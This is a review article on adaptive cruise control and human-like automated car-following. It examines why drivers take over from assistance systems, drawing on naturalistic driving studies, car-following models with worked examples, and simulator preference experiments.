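# Human-like automated car-following as a way to reduce driver takeovers

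## Adaptive cruise control, takeovers and the idea of human-like following

Adaptive cruise control (ACC) is a driver-assistance system that holds a car at a speed the driver has set and slows it behind slower traffic to keep a chosen gap. Carmakers introduced it in the 1990s as an extension of ordinary cruise control, which holds a set speed regardless of other cars. Mitsubishi's 1995 version could ease the throttle and downshift but could not brake. Many current systems can brake to a stop and follow in stop-and-go traffic.

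Drivers who use ACC often take back control when nothing has gone wrong and the car has not asked them to. Some researchers suspect this is partly because the car follows other vehicles differently from how the drivers would, and propose automation that follows more like a person. Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2024) built a controller on that idea in *Human-Machine Interaction in Automated Vehicles*, aiming to reduce unnecessary takeovers and keep the traffic behind the car steady.

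The international standard for ACC, ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2018), describes a controller that uses the distance to vehicles ahead, the car's own motion and the driver's commands to work out what to send to the engine and, in most systems, the brakes. On a clear road it regulates speed. When a slower car is in range, it regulates the gap without exceeding the set speed. The driver picks the gap from a few settings. Honda's *Adaptive Cruise Control (ACC) with Low Speed Follow*, an owner's manual, lists four, from 1.2 to 2.4 seconds, which at 65 mph come to between 34 and 70 metres. The manufacturer decides how early the car starts to slow for a vehicle ahead, how hard it brakes and how quickly it pulls away again. Human-like following is a proposal for how to make those decisions.

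### What the driver still has to do

The industry classifies driving automation on SAE International's scale, which runs from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 1 the system handles either speed or steering, so ACC alone is Level 1. At Level 2 it handles both, as when a car combines ACC with lane centring. The driver's duty is the same at both levels. According to the chart in SAE Update's *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2022), drivers are driving even with their feet off the pedals, and they must supervise constantly and steer, brake or accelerate as needed to maintain safety. Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation* gives a fuller list of Level 1 duties, in which the driver also decides when to switch the system on or off, and immediately takes over the whole driving task "whenever required or desired". A driver who takes over merely out of preference is therefore using the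 system properly.

Regulators have kept to this division. UN Regulation No 171, which covers systems that assist with both speed and steering, came into force on 22 September 2024. According to the suppliers' association CLEPA, it leaves the driver fully responsible for monitoring the surroundings and the system.

ACC's technical limits give good reason for this. ISO does not require ACC to react to stationary objects, or to objects moving at less than a tenth of the car's own speed. Honda warns that its system may not stop in time behind a vehicle that stops quickly, and tells drivers to be ready to brake.

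In the Honda, the driver can cancel ACC by braking while moving forward or by pressing a button on the steering wheel. Pressing the accelerator speeds the car up for as long as the pedal is held, with no alert even if there is a vehicle close ahead, and ACC resumes when the driver lets go. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, found that braking commonly switches the assistance off, while the accelerator may either override it or end it, depending on the platform.

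A takeover count based only on switches from "engaged" to "disengaged" will miss every accelerator override in a car like the Honda. In *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving*, Schwager, Grimm and colleagues (2024) counted interventions, which they defined to include short takeovers and changes to the set speed made without touching a pedal. Their rates are therefore not comparable with those from studies that count only disengagements.

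### Requested, mandatory and voluntary takeovers

Sometimes the system returns control to the driver. One Jaguar ACC system switches off when the car drops below 30 km/h, sounds a warning, slowly releases any braking, and displays the words "DRIVER INTERVENE". Honda's system beeps when the car ahead slows abruptly or another car cuts in. ACC stays on, but the driver has to brake.

Much more often, drivers take over without being asked. Schwager and colleagues had Porsche employees record a spoken reason for each intervention on their commutes, and sorted the answers into three main groups. First, drivers intervened when the car reached the edge of its operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a function is designed to work. For example, they stepped in at red lights because the system follows cars and speed limits but does not respond to traffic signals. Second, they corrected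 wrong sensor or map data, such as when the system mistook a parked car for the vehicle to follow. Third, they wanted the car to drive differently, such as when a driver accelerated because the system was taking a bend too slowly for their liking.

Takeovers in the first two groups are mandatory, whether or not a warning has sounded, because the system cannot handle the situation or is making a mistake. Takeovers from preference are voluntary, and they are the only kind that human-like following can address. A controller that leaves the gap a person would leave will still drive through a red light, and more natural braking does not correct a radar that is tracking the wrong car.

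The literature does not always make this distinction. Zhong and colleagues separate takeovers requested by the automation from voluntary ones, but when they report that voluntary takeovers are common, they explain the word as "not prompted by the system". By that definition, braking for a red light counts as voluntary. The figure they quote of one takeover about every four miles is better read as the rate of unprompted takeovers than as a measure of how many a change in driving style could prevent.

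Some takeovers also cannot be classified as voluntary or mandatory under any definition. Wang and Zhou describe one recorded approach to a slower car in which the factory system kept its acceleration near zero for most of the way and began to brake late, and the driver then braked sharply. Two standard car-following models, given the same data, began to slow earlier. Because the driver intervened, the recording cannot show whether the system would have braked hard enough. If it would have, the takeover was voluntary and earlier braking would be a matter of style, but if not, the takeover was mandatory and earlier braking would correct a fault.

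### How to describe the way one car follows another

Four quantities recur in this field. Take a car travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h), 50 metres behind another.

Time headway is the gap divided by the follower's own speed, here 2 seconds. ISO calls it the time gap, and the driver sets it on the steering wheel. It does not include the speed or acceleration of the car in front.

Time-to-collision (TTC) is the gap between two cars divided by the closing speed, which gives the time to impact if neither car changes speed. If a car travelling at 25 m/s is 50 m behind one travelling at 20 m/s, the gap closes at 5 m/s and TTC is 10 seconds. If both cars travel at the same speed, TTC is undefined, however short the gap.

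Looming is the inverse of TTC, closing speed divided by gap, here 0.1 per second. Wang and Zhou set it to zero when the gap is not closing, which makes it easier to work with than TTC, which goes to infinity. Looming is also closer to what a driver sees, since the car ahead appears to grow faster as looming rises. Wang and Zhou also point out that TTC can improve while the gap is still shrinking. It begins to lengthen once the follower is braking harder than the leader by more than the square of the closing speed divided by the gap. In the example that threshold is 25/50, or 0.5 m/s², which is gentle braking. With a 10-metre gap and the same closing speed it would be 2.5 m/s², so a driver who starts late has to brake much harder before TTC begins to lengthen.

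A line of cars is string stable if a disturbance in speed shrinks as it passes backwards from car to car. In *Adaptive Estimation-Based Safety-Critical Cruise Control of Vehicular Platoons* (2023), a lead car's speed swings by 0.2 m/s and the speeds of its three automated followers swing by 0.107, 0.061 and 0.037 m/s, so each follower's swing is a little over half that of the car ahead. If that ratio were above one, the swings would grow from car to car until one far enough back had to stop. Zhong and colleagues use a similar ratio, which compares how far each car deviates from the steady speed over the whole episode with how far the car ahead does. Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019) tested seven production ACC models in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?* and found that all were string unstable.

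A car-following model ties such quantities together by giving the follower's acceleration at each moment. The one that comes up most often is the intelligent driver model (IDM), which Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing (2000), in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, devised to reproduce the traffic jams they saw in data from German motorways:

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = a\left[1-\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^{4}-\left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^{2}\right], \qquad s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

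Here v is the car's speed, v₀ the speed it would hold on an empty road, s the gap and Δv the closing speed. The constants describe the driver's behaviour: a is the maximum acceleration, b a comfortable braking rate, s₀ the gap at standstill and T the time gap. The first two terms in the bracket bring the car's speed towards v₀. The last term slows the car, and its effect grows steeply as the actual gap s falls below the desired gap s*. The desired gap lengthens when the car is closing on its leader.

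Suppose v₀ is 35 m/s, T is 1.5 seconds and s₀ is 2 metres, and the car follows steadily at 25 m/s. Acceleration and closing speed are then both zero, and the formula rearranges to

$$s = \frac{s_0+vT}{\sqrt{1-(v/v_0)^4}} = \frac{2+37.5}{\sqrt{1-0.26}} \approx 46 \text{ metres.}$$

That is an actual headway of about 1.8 seconds, although T is 1.5. At the desired gap of 39.5 metres, the braking term is larger than the remaining acceleration term, so the car drops back until the two balance. As a result, the gap also depends on the set speed. Raising v₀ to 45 m/s, with nothing else changed, makes the car settle at about 41.5 metres.

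Suppose the leader then slows to 20 m/s. With commonly used values of a and b (0.73 and 1.67 m/s²), the closing speed adds about 57 metres to the desired gap, and the formula gives braking of about 2.7 m/s². Braking at 0.3 m/s² would be just enough to avoid a collision. Nobody would want so thin a margin, but many drivers with a 46-metre gap would probably lift off the accelerator before braking, so a model that reproduces motorway jams can still feel abrupt to the driver.

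### Four things "human-like" can mean

Human-like following can mean that the car follows as the average driver does. An engineer fits a model to recordings of many people and uses the result as the controller. This differs less from current practice than it might seem, because modern ACC already uses basic car-following principles, as Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2023) point out in *Car-Following Models*. Zhong and colleagues used the IDM to drive the automated car that their participants took over in a simulator, and used it again, in a mixture with three other models, to represent the human drivers behind. Whether a controller is human-like is therefore a matter of degree, and it depends on which aspect of driving one compares.

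"Human-like" can also mean that the car follows the way its own driver does. Hasenjäger, Heckmann and Wersing, in *A Survey of Personalization for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, describe systems with a learning mode and a running mode. In the learning mode, the car records a short stretch of manual driving and estimates the parameters of that person's following behavior, which it then applies in the running mode. A simpler variant assigns each driver to one of a few typical styles.

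People may not want to be driven the way they drive. Someone who follows closely when driving may want a larger gap when the car controls the speed. Hasenjäger and colleagues note that work on personalisation tacitly assumes drivers are most comfortable with a style like their own, and most of the systems they survey start from recordings of manual driving. The alternative is to let drivers state their preference, as they can already do with ACC's gap button. This leaves the driver in control, but it takes attention and works only for settings that people can readily understand. Learning from behaviour can capture much more, but the driver may no longer know why the car does what it does.

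Finally, an engineer may keep an ordinary controller and add a single human trait, and the way drivers recover from a cut-in is a good candidate. Suppose a car cuts in 20 metres ahead of the IDM car in the worked case, also travelling at 25 m/s. Looming is zero because the gap is not closing, but the formula still gives braking of 2.3 m/s² because the headway has fallen to 0.8 seconds. A driver might instead accept the short gap for a while and slowly return to the usual one. Some production systems already tolerate short gaps in a similar way. Honda warns that its ACC may even accelerate at a short distance if the car that cut in is faster.

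Here, "human-like" means driving that resembles how people drive in general, and "personalised" means driving fitted to one person's habits or wishes. A result about one does not carry over to the other without further evidence.

### The proposal as four claims

The case for human-like following rests on four claims, and each could fail while the others hold.

Human-like following can reduce takeovers only if drivers take over because the car follows differently from how they would. Zhong and colleagues suppose that these differences gradually build distrust until the driver steps in. Wang and Zhou found some support for this in on-road driving, where takeovers were more likely when the car was closing on the vehicle ahead faster, relative to the gap, than a model of human braking would have allowed. But this association doesn't establish that the difference caused the takeovers, and in the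 commutes Schwager and colleagues studied, only about 1% of interventions were adjustments to how the car followed another. If that proportion is typical, human-like following would address only a small share of interventions.

Engineers must also be able to make a controller follow like a human. Hasenjäger and colleagues describe the usual sequence of tests, which starts with playing recorded drives through the controller, then moves to a simulator and finally to real traffic. Passing the playback test shows that the controller can reproduce a recording, but not that a driver would recognise the result as human. People also drive differently from one day to the next, so even a single driver's style is not fixed.

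The central claim is that human-like following reduces takeovers. Testing it properly requires drivers who are free to take over and two controllers that differ in little besides how human-like they are. The second condition is hard to meet because a human-like controller may also be smoother or keep a longer gap. If drivers then take over less often, the smoothness or the gap may be the reason, and a controller that was not human-like but had the same smoothness or gap might have done as well.

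Finally, the effects on traffic and safety have to be acceptable. Human drivers are string unstable, and Zhong and colleagues concede that driving like them can conflict with damping disturbances, so their controller trades one against the other. The production systems that Gunter and colleagues tested were also unstable, so it is fairer to compare human-like following with the ACC that people have now than with an ideal one. Zhong and colleagues also acknowledge that reducing interventions takes away some of the driver's freedom of action and may carry risks, but say they aim to prevent only unnecessary interventions. This answers the concern only to the extent that the controller leaves necessary interventions alone.

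## Why drivers take over: records from everyday driving

The argument for human-like following starts from the claim that drivers take over because the car follows other vehicles differently from how they would. Recordings of everyday driving are the natural place to check this, but for a long time researchers had data only on the car's movement and had to infer the driver's reason for taking over from that.

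In 1996 and 1997 a team at the University of Michigan lent ten cars with an early ACC to 108 volunteers, who used them in place of their own for two to five weeks. The ACC slowed the car only by closing the throttle and downshifting, so the driver had to do any firm braking. Takeover counts from cars like these apply to much weaker systems than the ones on sale now.

*Optimization and Personalization of Assisted Driving Functions based on Implicit Driver Feedback* (Schwager, 2026) reviews a five-month test that the Dutch road authority ran with 19 drivers in 2006, along with later American work. Pauwelussen, with Minderhoud and later Feenstra, found that the Dutch drivers began about 80% of their takeovers with the accelerator and 20% with the brake, at speeds between 70 and 130 km/h. From the gaps and speeds around each takeover, they inferred four motives: adjusting speed before a lane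 change, avoiding an illegal pass on the wrong side, making or refusing room for a merging car, and escaping a situation the ACC could not handle. Only the merging cases have much to do with the gap the car keeps, and even in those the driver was mainly responding to another driver.

Morando and colleagues' 2020 study of Tesla's Autopilot and Gershon and colleagues' 2021 study of Cadillac's Super Cruise both used data from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's ongoing collection of everyday drives. In both studies, drivers took control back far more often than the system gave it up. Super Cruise is a Level 2 system that allows hands-free driving on motorways. Gershon and colleagues followed 14 of its users for a month each and counted 2,610 transfers of control away from the automation, of which drivers started 84%. Two annotators sorted the 399 cases in which a driver went straight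 from Super Cruise to manual driving, and attributed 56% to an immediate reaction, 32% to longer-term planning and 12% to a manoeuvre.

Yang and colleagues grouped 739 takeovers from the same collection by the car's speed, acceleration and steering. In the largest group, with 467 takeovers, speed and steering barely changed, so the car's movement gives almost no indication of why the drivers took over.

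### The reasons drivers gave

Schwager and colleagues dealt with this by asking the drivers. They recruited 26 people from Porsche's driver-assistance department, leaving out anyone who had helped to develop the system under test, and excluded the data of nine because of logger faults and poor annotations. Each driver commuted in a Cayenne or a 911 for about a week on a familiar route in south-western Germany. Drivers were told to use the system as much as possible and to take over whenever they felt the need. After each takeover, they were to hand control back and say into a phone on the windscreen what they had done, where, why, and what they had wanted the car to do. The researchers labeled these recordings by hand.

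The system follows other cars with ordinary ACC, but it also adopts the speed limit as its set speed and uses map data to slow for bends, turns and roundabouts. The driver steers. In the recount that Schwager published in the thesis, the 17 drivers intervened 3,347 times in 92.8 hours and 4,334 km, about once every 100 seconds.

| Reason for intervening | Interventions | Share, weighting each driver equally |
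|---|---|---|
| Preference: speed on straight roads | 968 | 25.2% |
| Preference: speed in bends, turns and roundabouts | 458 | 14.4% |
| Preference: when to speed up or slow down for a new limit | 366 | 10.1% |
| Preference: strength of acceleration | 79 | 2.3% |
| Preference: distance to the car ahead | 46 | 1.5% |
| Situation outside the design domain | 798 | 27.5% |
| Wrong sensor or map data | 401 | 12.7% |
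| Unintentional, unexplained or other | 231 | 6.5% |

*Counts and shares from Schwager.*

More than half of the interventions were therefore voluntary, which is encouraging for efforts to reduce them. Very few of these concerned following, even though a slower car ahead governed drivers' speed for 31% of the time, or about 29 hours, with only 14% of the distance on motorways. Drivers made 46 following adjustments in those 29 hours, or 1.6 an hour. If the other preference interventions all fell in the remaining 64 hours, drivers made those at about 29 an hour.

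The count of 46 probably understates drivers' dissatisfaction with following. It leaves out changes to the ACC's gap setting, which drivers could make freely, and Schwager thinks the count would have been higher if they could not. Changing the gap already gave drivers some of what a human-like controller promises. The count also leaves out reactions to cars cutting in, which were classed as situations outside the design domain, and 212 errors about the vehicle ahead, which were classed as wrong data. In the 2024 analysis, nearly half of such errors were cars the system had missed, and about a quarter were cars it kept following after they had turned off or changed lane. Even if better following could have prevented all of these errors, every interaction with traffic in other lanes, and the 46 adjustments, they would make up only about 11% of the interventions.

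Drivers' complaints about following were mostly that the car was slow. The most common case was a driver pressing the accelerator in stop-and-go traffic because the car was "too sluggish" in closing the gap.

Drivers' written comments from the end of the week support the idea of human-like driving more than the counts do. Many described the system as too rigid and machine-like. Several said it braked early and hard for a lower speed limit while the traffic around them slowed gently, which made them feel like an obstacle. These drivers were complaining that the system didn't drive like other people, though their complaints were about its choice of speed.

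Schwager and colleagues also tested an assumption other researchers had taken for granted, that drivers who intervene more are less satisfied. Each driver rated the system on a five-point scale, and the rank correlation between rating and interventions per minute was −0.60 (p = 0.011). The correlation was −0.59 for interventions from preference alone and −0.32 for those outside the design domain, which is indistinguishable from zero in a sample of 17. Schwager and colleagues suggest that drivers forgive a system for failing in situations it wasn't built for. That may be right, but 17 drivers are too few to show that the two correlations differ, since the plausible range for −0.59 is about −0.85 to −0.1, which includes −0.32.

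The correlation also does not show that reducing interventions would make drivers more satisfied, because it compares people who all used the same controller. Someone who is hard to please will intervene a lot and give a low rating, and so may someone whose commute has many awkward roundabouts. All 17 drivers agreed that they would be more satisfied if they had to intervene less, but most people would probably agree with that. A low number of interventions can also mean that the driver has given up rather than that they are satisfied. One driver with a long commute got tired of correcting the car and put up with it, and another said that intervening sometimes felt futile because the car went on driving in the same way.

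### Consistent only at particular places

If drivers have stable preferences, an engineer could infer them from interventions and adjust the controller to match. Schwager examined how stable the preferences were, as groundwork for a controller that learns from interventions. The analysis covered six kinds of place (straight roads, rises in the speed limit, drops in the limit, roundabouts, bends and turns). For each pass on which a driver could have intervened, Schwager checked whether the driver did.

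Drivers intervened most often at roundabouts, where they raised the speed on 66% of passes, compared with 34% on straight roads and 16% in bends. Individual drivers were not much more consistent. Only four of the 17 intervened in the same direction on at least 90% of their passes through roundabouts, and none did so at any other kind of place. A rule such as "this driver likes to take bends faster" would therefore have been wrong much of the time for nearly everyone.

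The pattern was much clearer at individual places. Schwager looked at 1,185 pairings of a driver with a stretch of road, each with at least three usable passes. The driver intervened on at least two-thirds of the passes in 29% of the pairings and on no more than a quarter in 59%. Only 12% fell in between. The consistent places accounted for 84% of the 1,500 preference interventions in this set.

The consistency looks real, although some of it could be luck because most places had only three to five passes. If every pass on a straight road had carried the same 34% chance of an intervention, roughly 30% to 50% of the pairings would have been mixed, depending on the number of passes, but only 12% were. Part of the difference arises because some drivers intervened nearly everywhere and others hardly at all, but few drivers were that uniform. The 84% is best read as an upper limit on what adjusting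 those places could achieve, because Schwager identified the consistent places from the same drives that supplied the interventions.

Most research on personalised following fits one set of parameters to a driver and applies it everywhere. If following preferences depend on place as much as speed preferences do, a driver who wants a short gap at one junction may not want it on the next road, and a single setting will annoy that driver somewhere. Schwager's analysis cannot show whether they do, because it excluded every pass on which a slower car ahead held the driver back.

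### Switching off and overriding

Varotto, Farah and colleagues (2020) studied car-following much more directly in *Adaptations in driver behaviour characteristics during control transitions*. They had 23 BMW employees drive a 5 Series with stop-and-go ACC on the A99 motorway near Munich during peak hours. After a training stretch, each employee drove 35.5 km with instructions to drive normally and to use the ACC only when they thought it appropriate.

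Drivers took over 326 times, or about once every 2.5 km. In 207 cases they pressed the accelerator, which overrode the ACC until they let go. In the other 119 they switched it off, 100 times with the brake and 19 times with the button. The ACC disengaged on its own 52 times, mostly because the car had stood still for more than three seconds. It issued a takeover request only twice, both times after another car had cut in and the ACC's strongest braking, 3 m/s², was not enough.

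In the recordings, the car was on average closing on a slower leader before drivers switched the ACC off. They braked, released the pedal after a few seconds, and ten seconds later the ACC was back on in nearly 29% of the records. Before an accelerator override, the leader was pulling away and the ACC car was slowing slightly. In earlier analyses, the same group also found that drivers switch the system off when leaving the motorway, and that they override it within a few seconds of activating it or when the car is slowing.

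The drivers complained that the car was slow to close up on the vehicle ahead and slow to brake, and they made nearly two-thirds of their takeovers by pressing the accelerator. The Dutch and Porsche drivers also took over with the accelerator more often than with the brake. A controller that imitated only the way people brake would not prevent most of these takeovers.

The 23 drivers also varied widely in how often they took over. One overrode the ACC 43 times in a single drive, about a fifth of all the overrides, while another never did. Switch-offs ranged from one to 13 per driver. The group average is therefore a poor guide to individual drivers.

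Drivers may have been reacting to how risky the automated driving felt rather than to how much it differed from their own. Varotto (2018), in *Driver Behaviour during Control Transitions between Adaptive Cruise Control and Manual Driving*, modelled the same decisions with Risk Allostasis Theory, according to which drivers act to keep the risk they feel within a range they accept. On that view, a driver brakes because the approach feels too risky and accelerates because a wide gap feels needlessly safe. A controller could then reduce takeovers by keeping felt risk in the right range, whether or not it drove like a person. A car that drives as its driver does will usually feel about as risky as manual driving, but if people accept less risk when the car is in control, it could still feel too risky.

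### 16,446 takeovers

The largest public collection of takeovers is ADAS-TO, which Wang and Zhou assembled from cars running software built on openpilot, an open-source assistance system that owners can install themselves. It contains 16,446 clips from 364 drivers, 2,585 drives and 99 vehicle models, mostly in North America. In about two-thirds of the clips, the car's factory system was driving and openpilot only recorded, while in the rest openpilot was driving. Each 20-second clip is centered on the moment the assistance switched off and combines video of the road with the car's speed, pedal and steering signals and the distance to the vehicle ahead.

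The drivers were not asked why they took over. Wang and Zhou used rules based on steering, turn signals and speed to flag likely manoeuvres, and reviewers then watched the clips alongside the recorded signals. They labelled 4,192 clips as turns, 2,581 as lane changes and 3,090 as stops at lights, signs or similar controls, which together make up 60% of the collection. Another 254 were too unusual or unclear to use. In the remaining 6,329 clips, the driver carried on in lane or behind another car, and Wang and Zhou kept 6,206 of these after a final check.

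The labels are fairly rough. When the team relabelled 325 clips without seeing the original labels, the new labels matched the originals 79% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.53. The team did not record who had reviewed which clips, so some members may have been checking their own work.

Better car-following would have prevented few of the takeovers for turns, lane changes and stops at signals, because the driver wanted to do something that the system was not doing. It could therefore have prevented at most about 38% of the takeovers. Even that is a high estimate, since those 6,206 clips include many in which the driver only corrected the steering. In 2,031 of the 6,206 clips, or 12% of the whole collection, the car was still closing on a vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. Earlier braking could most plausibly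 have made a difference in these cases.

A different driving style could not have prevented some of that 12%. Wang and Zhou separately reviewed 749 safety-critical takeovers and found that 323 involved rapid closing on a vehicle ahead. In 97 of those, the vehicle was visible in the video but missing from the recorded signals, or it appeared in them late or in the wrong place. This may be a logging error, since the recordings don't include the factory system's own record of what it was tracking. But if the car's controller had also not detected the vehicle, it could not have responded to it.

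The upper limit could also be too low. If a driver pulls out because the car has dropped too far behind a lorry, the takeover is classed as a lane change. A bigger gap is that Wang and Zhou count only switches from engaged to disengaged, so they miss many accelerator overrides, the most common kind of takeover in Munich.

These percentages are not rates for drivers in general. The collection contains clips of takeovers but no complete record of the driving between them, so it cannot show how often people take over per hour or per kilometre. People who install openpilot and share their recordings are unlikely to be typical ACC users. A few of them also contributed far more than the rest. In one of Wang and Zhou's analyses, five of the 182 drivers supplied about a quarter of the takeovers. A sample with more town driving would include more takeovers for turns and red lights, so better car-following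 could prevent a smaller share of all takeovers, even if the ACC behaved identically.

### A test of whether unlikeness matters

Wang and Zhou also used the recordings to ask whether drivers are more likely to take over when the car departs from what a person would do. They needed a model of what a person would do, and took it from the seconds after takeover, when the driver was in control. They found 822 takeovers after which the driver stayed behind the same vehicle for at least five seconds, and fitted to them a car-following formula that Gazis, Herman and Rothery published in 1961. While the car is closing on the one ahead, the fitted version is

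$$a = -3.21\; v^{0.74}\; s^{-0.22}\; \Lambda$$

where a is the acceleration the driver aims for, v the car's speed in m/s, s the gap in metres and Λ the looming, with gap and looming taken 0.34 seconds earlier. Doubling the looming doubles the braking, and the same looming brings harder braking at higher speed. For drivers whose data had played no part in the fit, the formula predicted the gap over the next five seconds with a typical error of 1.34 metres. The IDM did equally well, at 1.35.

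When a car travels at 30 m/s, 50 metres behind one doing 25 m/s, the closing speed is 5 m/s and the looming is 0.1 per second. The speed term is 12.4 and the gap term is 0.42, so the formula gives braking of 3.21 × 12.4 × 0.42 × 0.1, or about 1.7 m/s². At half the gap, it would give 3.9 m/s².

Wang and Zhou then apply the formula to the period before the takeover, when the assistance was still driving. For each moment, they go back one second and start a simulated car with the speed, gap and acceleration the real car had then. The simulated car follows the formula for one second, while the vehicle ahead moves as recorded. They then subtract the simulated car's looming from the real car's. They call any positive difference excess looming, and it measures how much faster the real car is using up its gap than a human driver would have allowed.

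If the ACC in the example does nothing for that second and holds 30 m/s, the gap shrinks to 45 metres and looming rises to 0.111. The simulated car begins to brake, but Wang and Zhou allow a response lag of 0.3 seconds, so it loses only about 1.2 m/s. It ends up 45.5 metres behind and closing at 3.8 m/s, with a looming of 0.083. The excess is about 0.03 per second, which is large compared with the main sample, where the median was under 0.004 and nine readings in ten were below 0.015.

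Wang and Zhou compared approaches that ended in a takeover with approaches from the same drives that did not. The main sample had 1,887 approaches and 308 takeovers, and excluded any approach in which the driver had touched the controls in the three seconds before closing began. They followed each approach for up to three seconds and estimated the chance of a takeover in every quarter-second, adjusting for speed, closing speed, the looming itself, how fast it was changing and how long the approach had lasted. The odds of a takeover were about 20% higher for each additional 0.01 per second of excess looming (95% interval 10% to 31%). If that relation holds so far from the typical values, the odds for the idle ACC in the example would be about two-thirds higher than for a car that had braked like the simulated one and was otherwise in the same situation.

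The result held when Wang and Zhou matched approaches within the same drive, left out the five most prolific drivers, or counted from the driver's first touch of a pedal. It is the best evidence from the road that differences between automated and human braking matter to drivers, but it is modest for several reasons.

Excess looming adds little to prediction. The model gave a quarter-second that contained a takeover a higher risk than one that didn't 75.6% of the time without excess looming, and 76.5% of the time with it. When Wang and Zhou set an alarm that went off falsely in about 5% of the comparison approaches, the full model caught fewer than half of the takeovers (148 of 308), and only 90 of those at least a second ahead.

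It is also unclear whether the measure captures human-likeness. Wang and Zhou got nearly the same gain when they replaced their formula with the IDM or with Gipps's older car-following model. A flexible machine-learning model did about as well using recent speeds and gaps, without any built-in model of a human driver. All three formulas slow the car when it closes on another, so excess looming may indicate little more than that the car is late to brake. Showing that human-likeness matters would require a reference model that brakes in good time but not as a human would, and evidence that departures from it predict takeovers less well.

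The human reference describes drivers who had just decided to take over, most of them by braking, and they probably brake harder than they would on an ordinary approach. In the example, steady braking of 0.25 m/s² would be just enough to avoid a collision, and the formula gives nearly seven times that.

The gain may also depend on who built the controller. When Wang and Zhou refitted the model separately for each type, excess looming improved prediction by 0.010 with openpilot and by 0.002 with factory ACC (interval −0.011 to 0.014). They caution that these figures don't establish a difference between the two. The figures also don't establish a benefit for factory ACC, which is what most people drive.

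Excess looming can also be positive only while the car is closing on the one ahead, so a car that hangs back, or is slow to pull away when traffic moves, produces none. The test therefore cannot address the accelerator complaints from Munich and Porsche, and only 15 of the 308 takeovers in the main sample began with the accelerator. It also covers only the preceding second, so it does not test Zhong and colleagues' idea that distrust accumulates gradually.

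### What happens just after the takeover

Taking over does not immediately make the situation safer. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. In 78.5% of these, the minimum time-to-collision was lower in the next five seconds than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time-to-collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the assistance switched off.

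The 78.5% mostly reflects the time that braking takes to work and is not evidence that drivers make things worse. When a car closes at a constant speed, its time-to-collision falls every second. In the example it is 10 seconds at 50 metres and 9 seconds at 45. Wang and Zhou also include the moment of switching off in the later window but not in the earlier one, so any approach on which time-to-collision was still falling at that moment counts as having got worse. They conclude that emergency braking support should keep assessing the situation while the brakes take effect, and not treat the driver's first touch of the pedal as the end of the problem.

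A driver who takes over because the car is braking late also starts braking late, and has less room than a controller that had begun to slow a few seconds earlier. A human-like controller that braked in time could spare the driver both the takeover and the awkward seconds after it. These recordings cannot show whether the driver would have left such a controller engaged.

### Reasons and alternatives that recordings leave out

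Recordings show what drivers did, but not why. In 66 of the 308 takeovers in the main sample, Wang and Zhou found either no driver input or only an input from well before the assistance switched off, so the driver may not have caused the change. In the rest, a driver who braked could have done so out of fear, impatience, or habit, or because they planned to leave at the next exit.

It helps that the Porsche drivers gave their reasons, but they did so afterwards and in a few words, and they worked in the department responsible for such systems. Stated reasons also don't show what a driver would have done with a different controller. Someone who calls the ACC sluggish may still press the accelerator with a quicker one, because they want to get home or enjoy having a foot on the pedal.

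The records also don't show what would have happened if the driver had waited, because once the driver brakes, the ACC no longer responds to the rest of the approach. In the example, an ACC that did nothing until the gap was down to 10 metres could still avoid the car ahead by braking at 1.25 m/s², as long as that car kept its speed. The BMW in Munich could brake at more than twice that rate. By that arithmetic, a driver who takes over at 50 metres does so unnecessarily. But the driver can't know at 50 metres whether the ACC has detected the car ahead, and in some of the rapid-closing clips it may not have, so taking over can be the right decision even when it turns out to have been unnecessary.

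This makes it harder to sort takeovers into voluntary and mandatory. It also suggests that earlier braking might also reduce takeovers by showing the driver that the system has detected the car ahead. Gentle early braking might do that equally well even if it did not resemble human driving. To separate the effect of early braking from that of human-likeness, researchers would have to put the same drivers behind the same leading car with controllers that brake equally early but differ in how closely they imitate human driving.

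## Do people want a car that drives as they do? Preference experiments

Road recordings show drivers using whatever controller their car came with. In an experiment, researchers choose how the car drives, so they can test whether people want it to drive as they do. The results so far conflict. In some experiments people preferred a driving style like their own, and in others a more defensive one, with lower speeds, longer gaps and gentler acceleration and braking.

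If people want a car that drives more defensively than they do, personalised car-following that accurately copies their driving will displease many of them and may give them a new reason to take over. Most of the experiments used simulated or staged fully self-driving cars, and car-following was only part of what those cars did.

### Riding in a replay of one's own driving

*Should my car drive as I do?* (Griesche, Nicolay and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment in a moving simulator at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), and *Should My Vehicle Drive As I Do?* (Käthner and Griesche, 2017) gives the details. In the first session, 41 drivers each overtook slower cars 75 times, with the left lane free, with a car in it doing 140 km/h, or with one doing 160 km/h. The researchers sorted the manoeuvres in each situation into four typical styles. Three months later, 35 of the drivers returned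 to ride in a simulated Level 2 car. In each trial they rode through three versions of the manoeuvre, each about 40 seconds long and drawn from the typical styles and their own recorded one, and picked the best and the worst.

Most drivers preferred their own style or a similar one, though some chose a very different one. Nobody liked small safety margins combined with high acceleration. Even drivers who left short gaps and swung out sharply in their own driving wanted the automation to leave longer gaps and move sideways more gently.

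Käthner and Griesche also asked whether adapting the car to each driver works better than using one style for everyone. They scored each style by subtracting its "worst" votes from its "best" votes and dividing by the number of times it appeared, so scores run from −1 to 1. The best single style for everyone scored 0.41 with the left lane free and 0.23 in each of the other two situations. Styles chosen for each driver scored 0.48, 0.40 and 0.48 in the same situations. They chose these styles with a formula that predicts a driver's preferred style from their manual driving, so the gain comes from predicting what drivers want, not from copying how they drive. The gain may be somewhat overstated, because they do not report testing the formula on drivers whose ratings were not used to build it.

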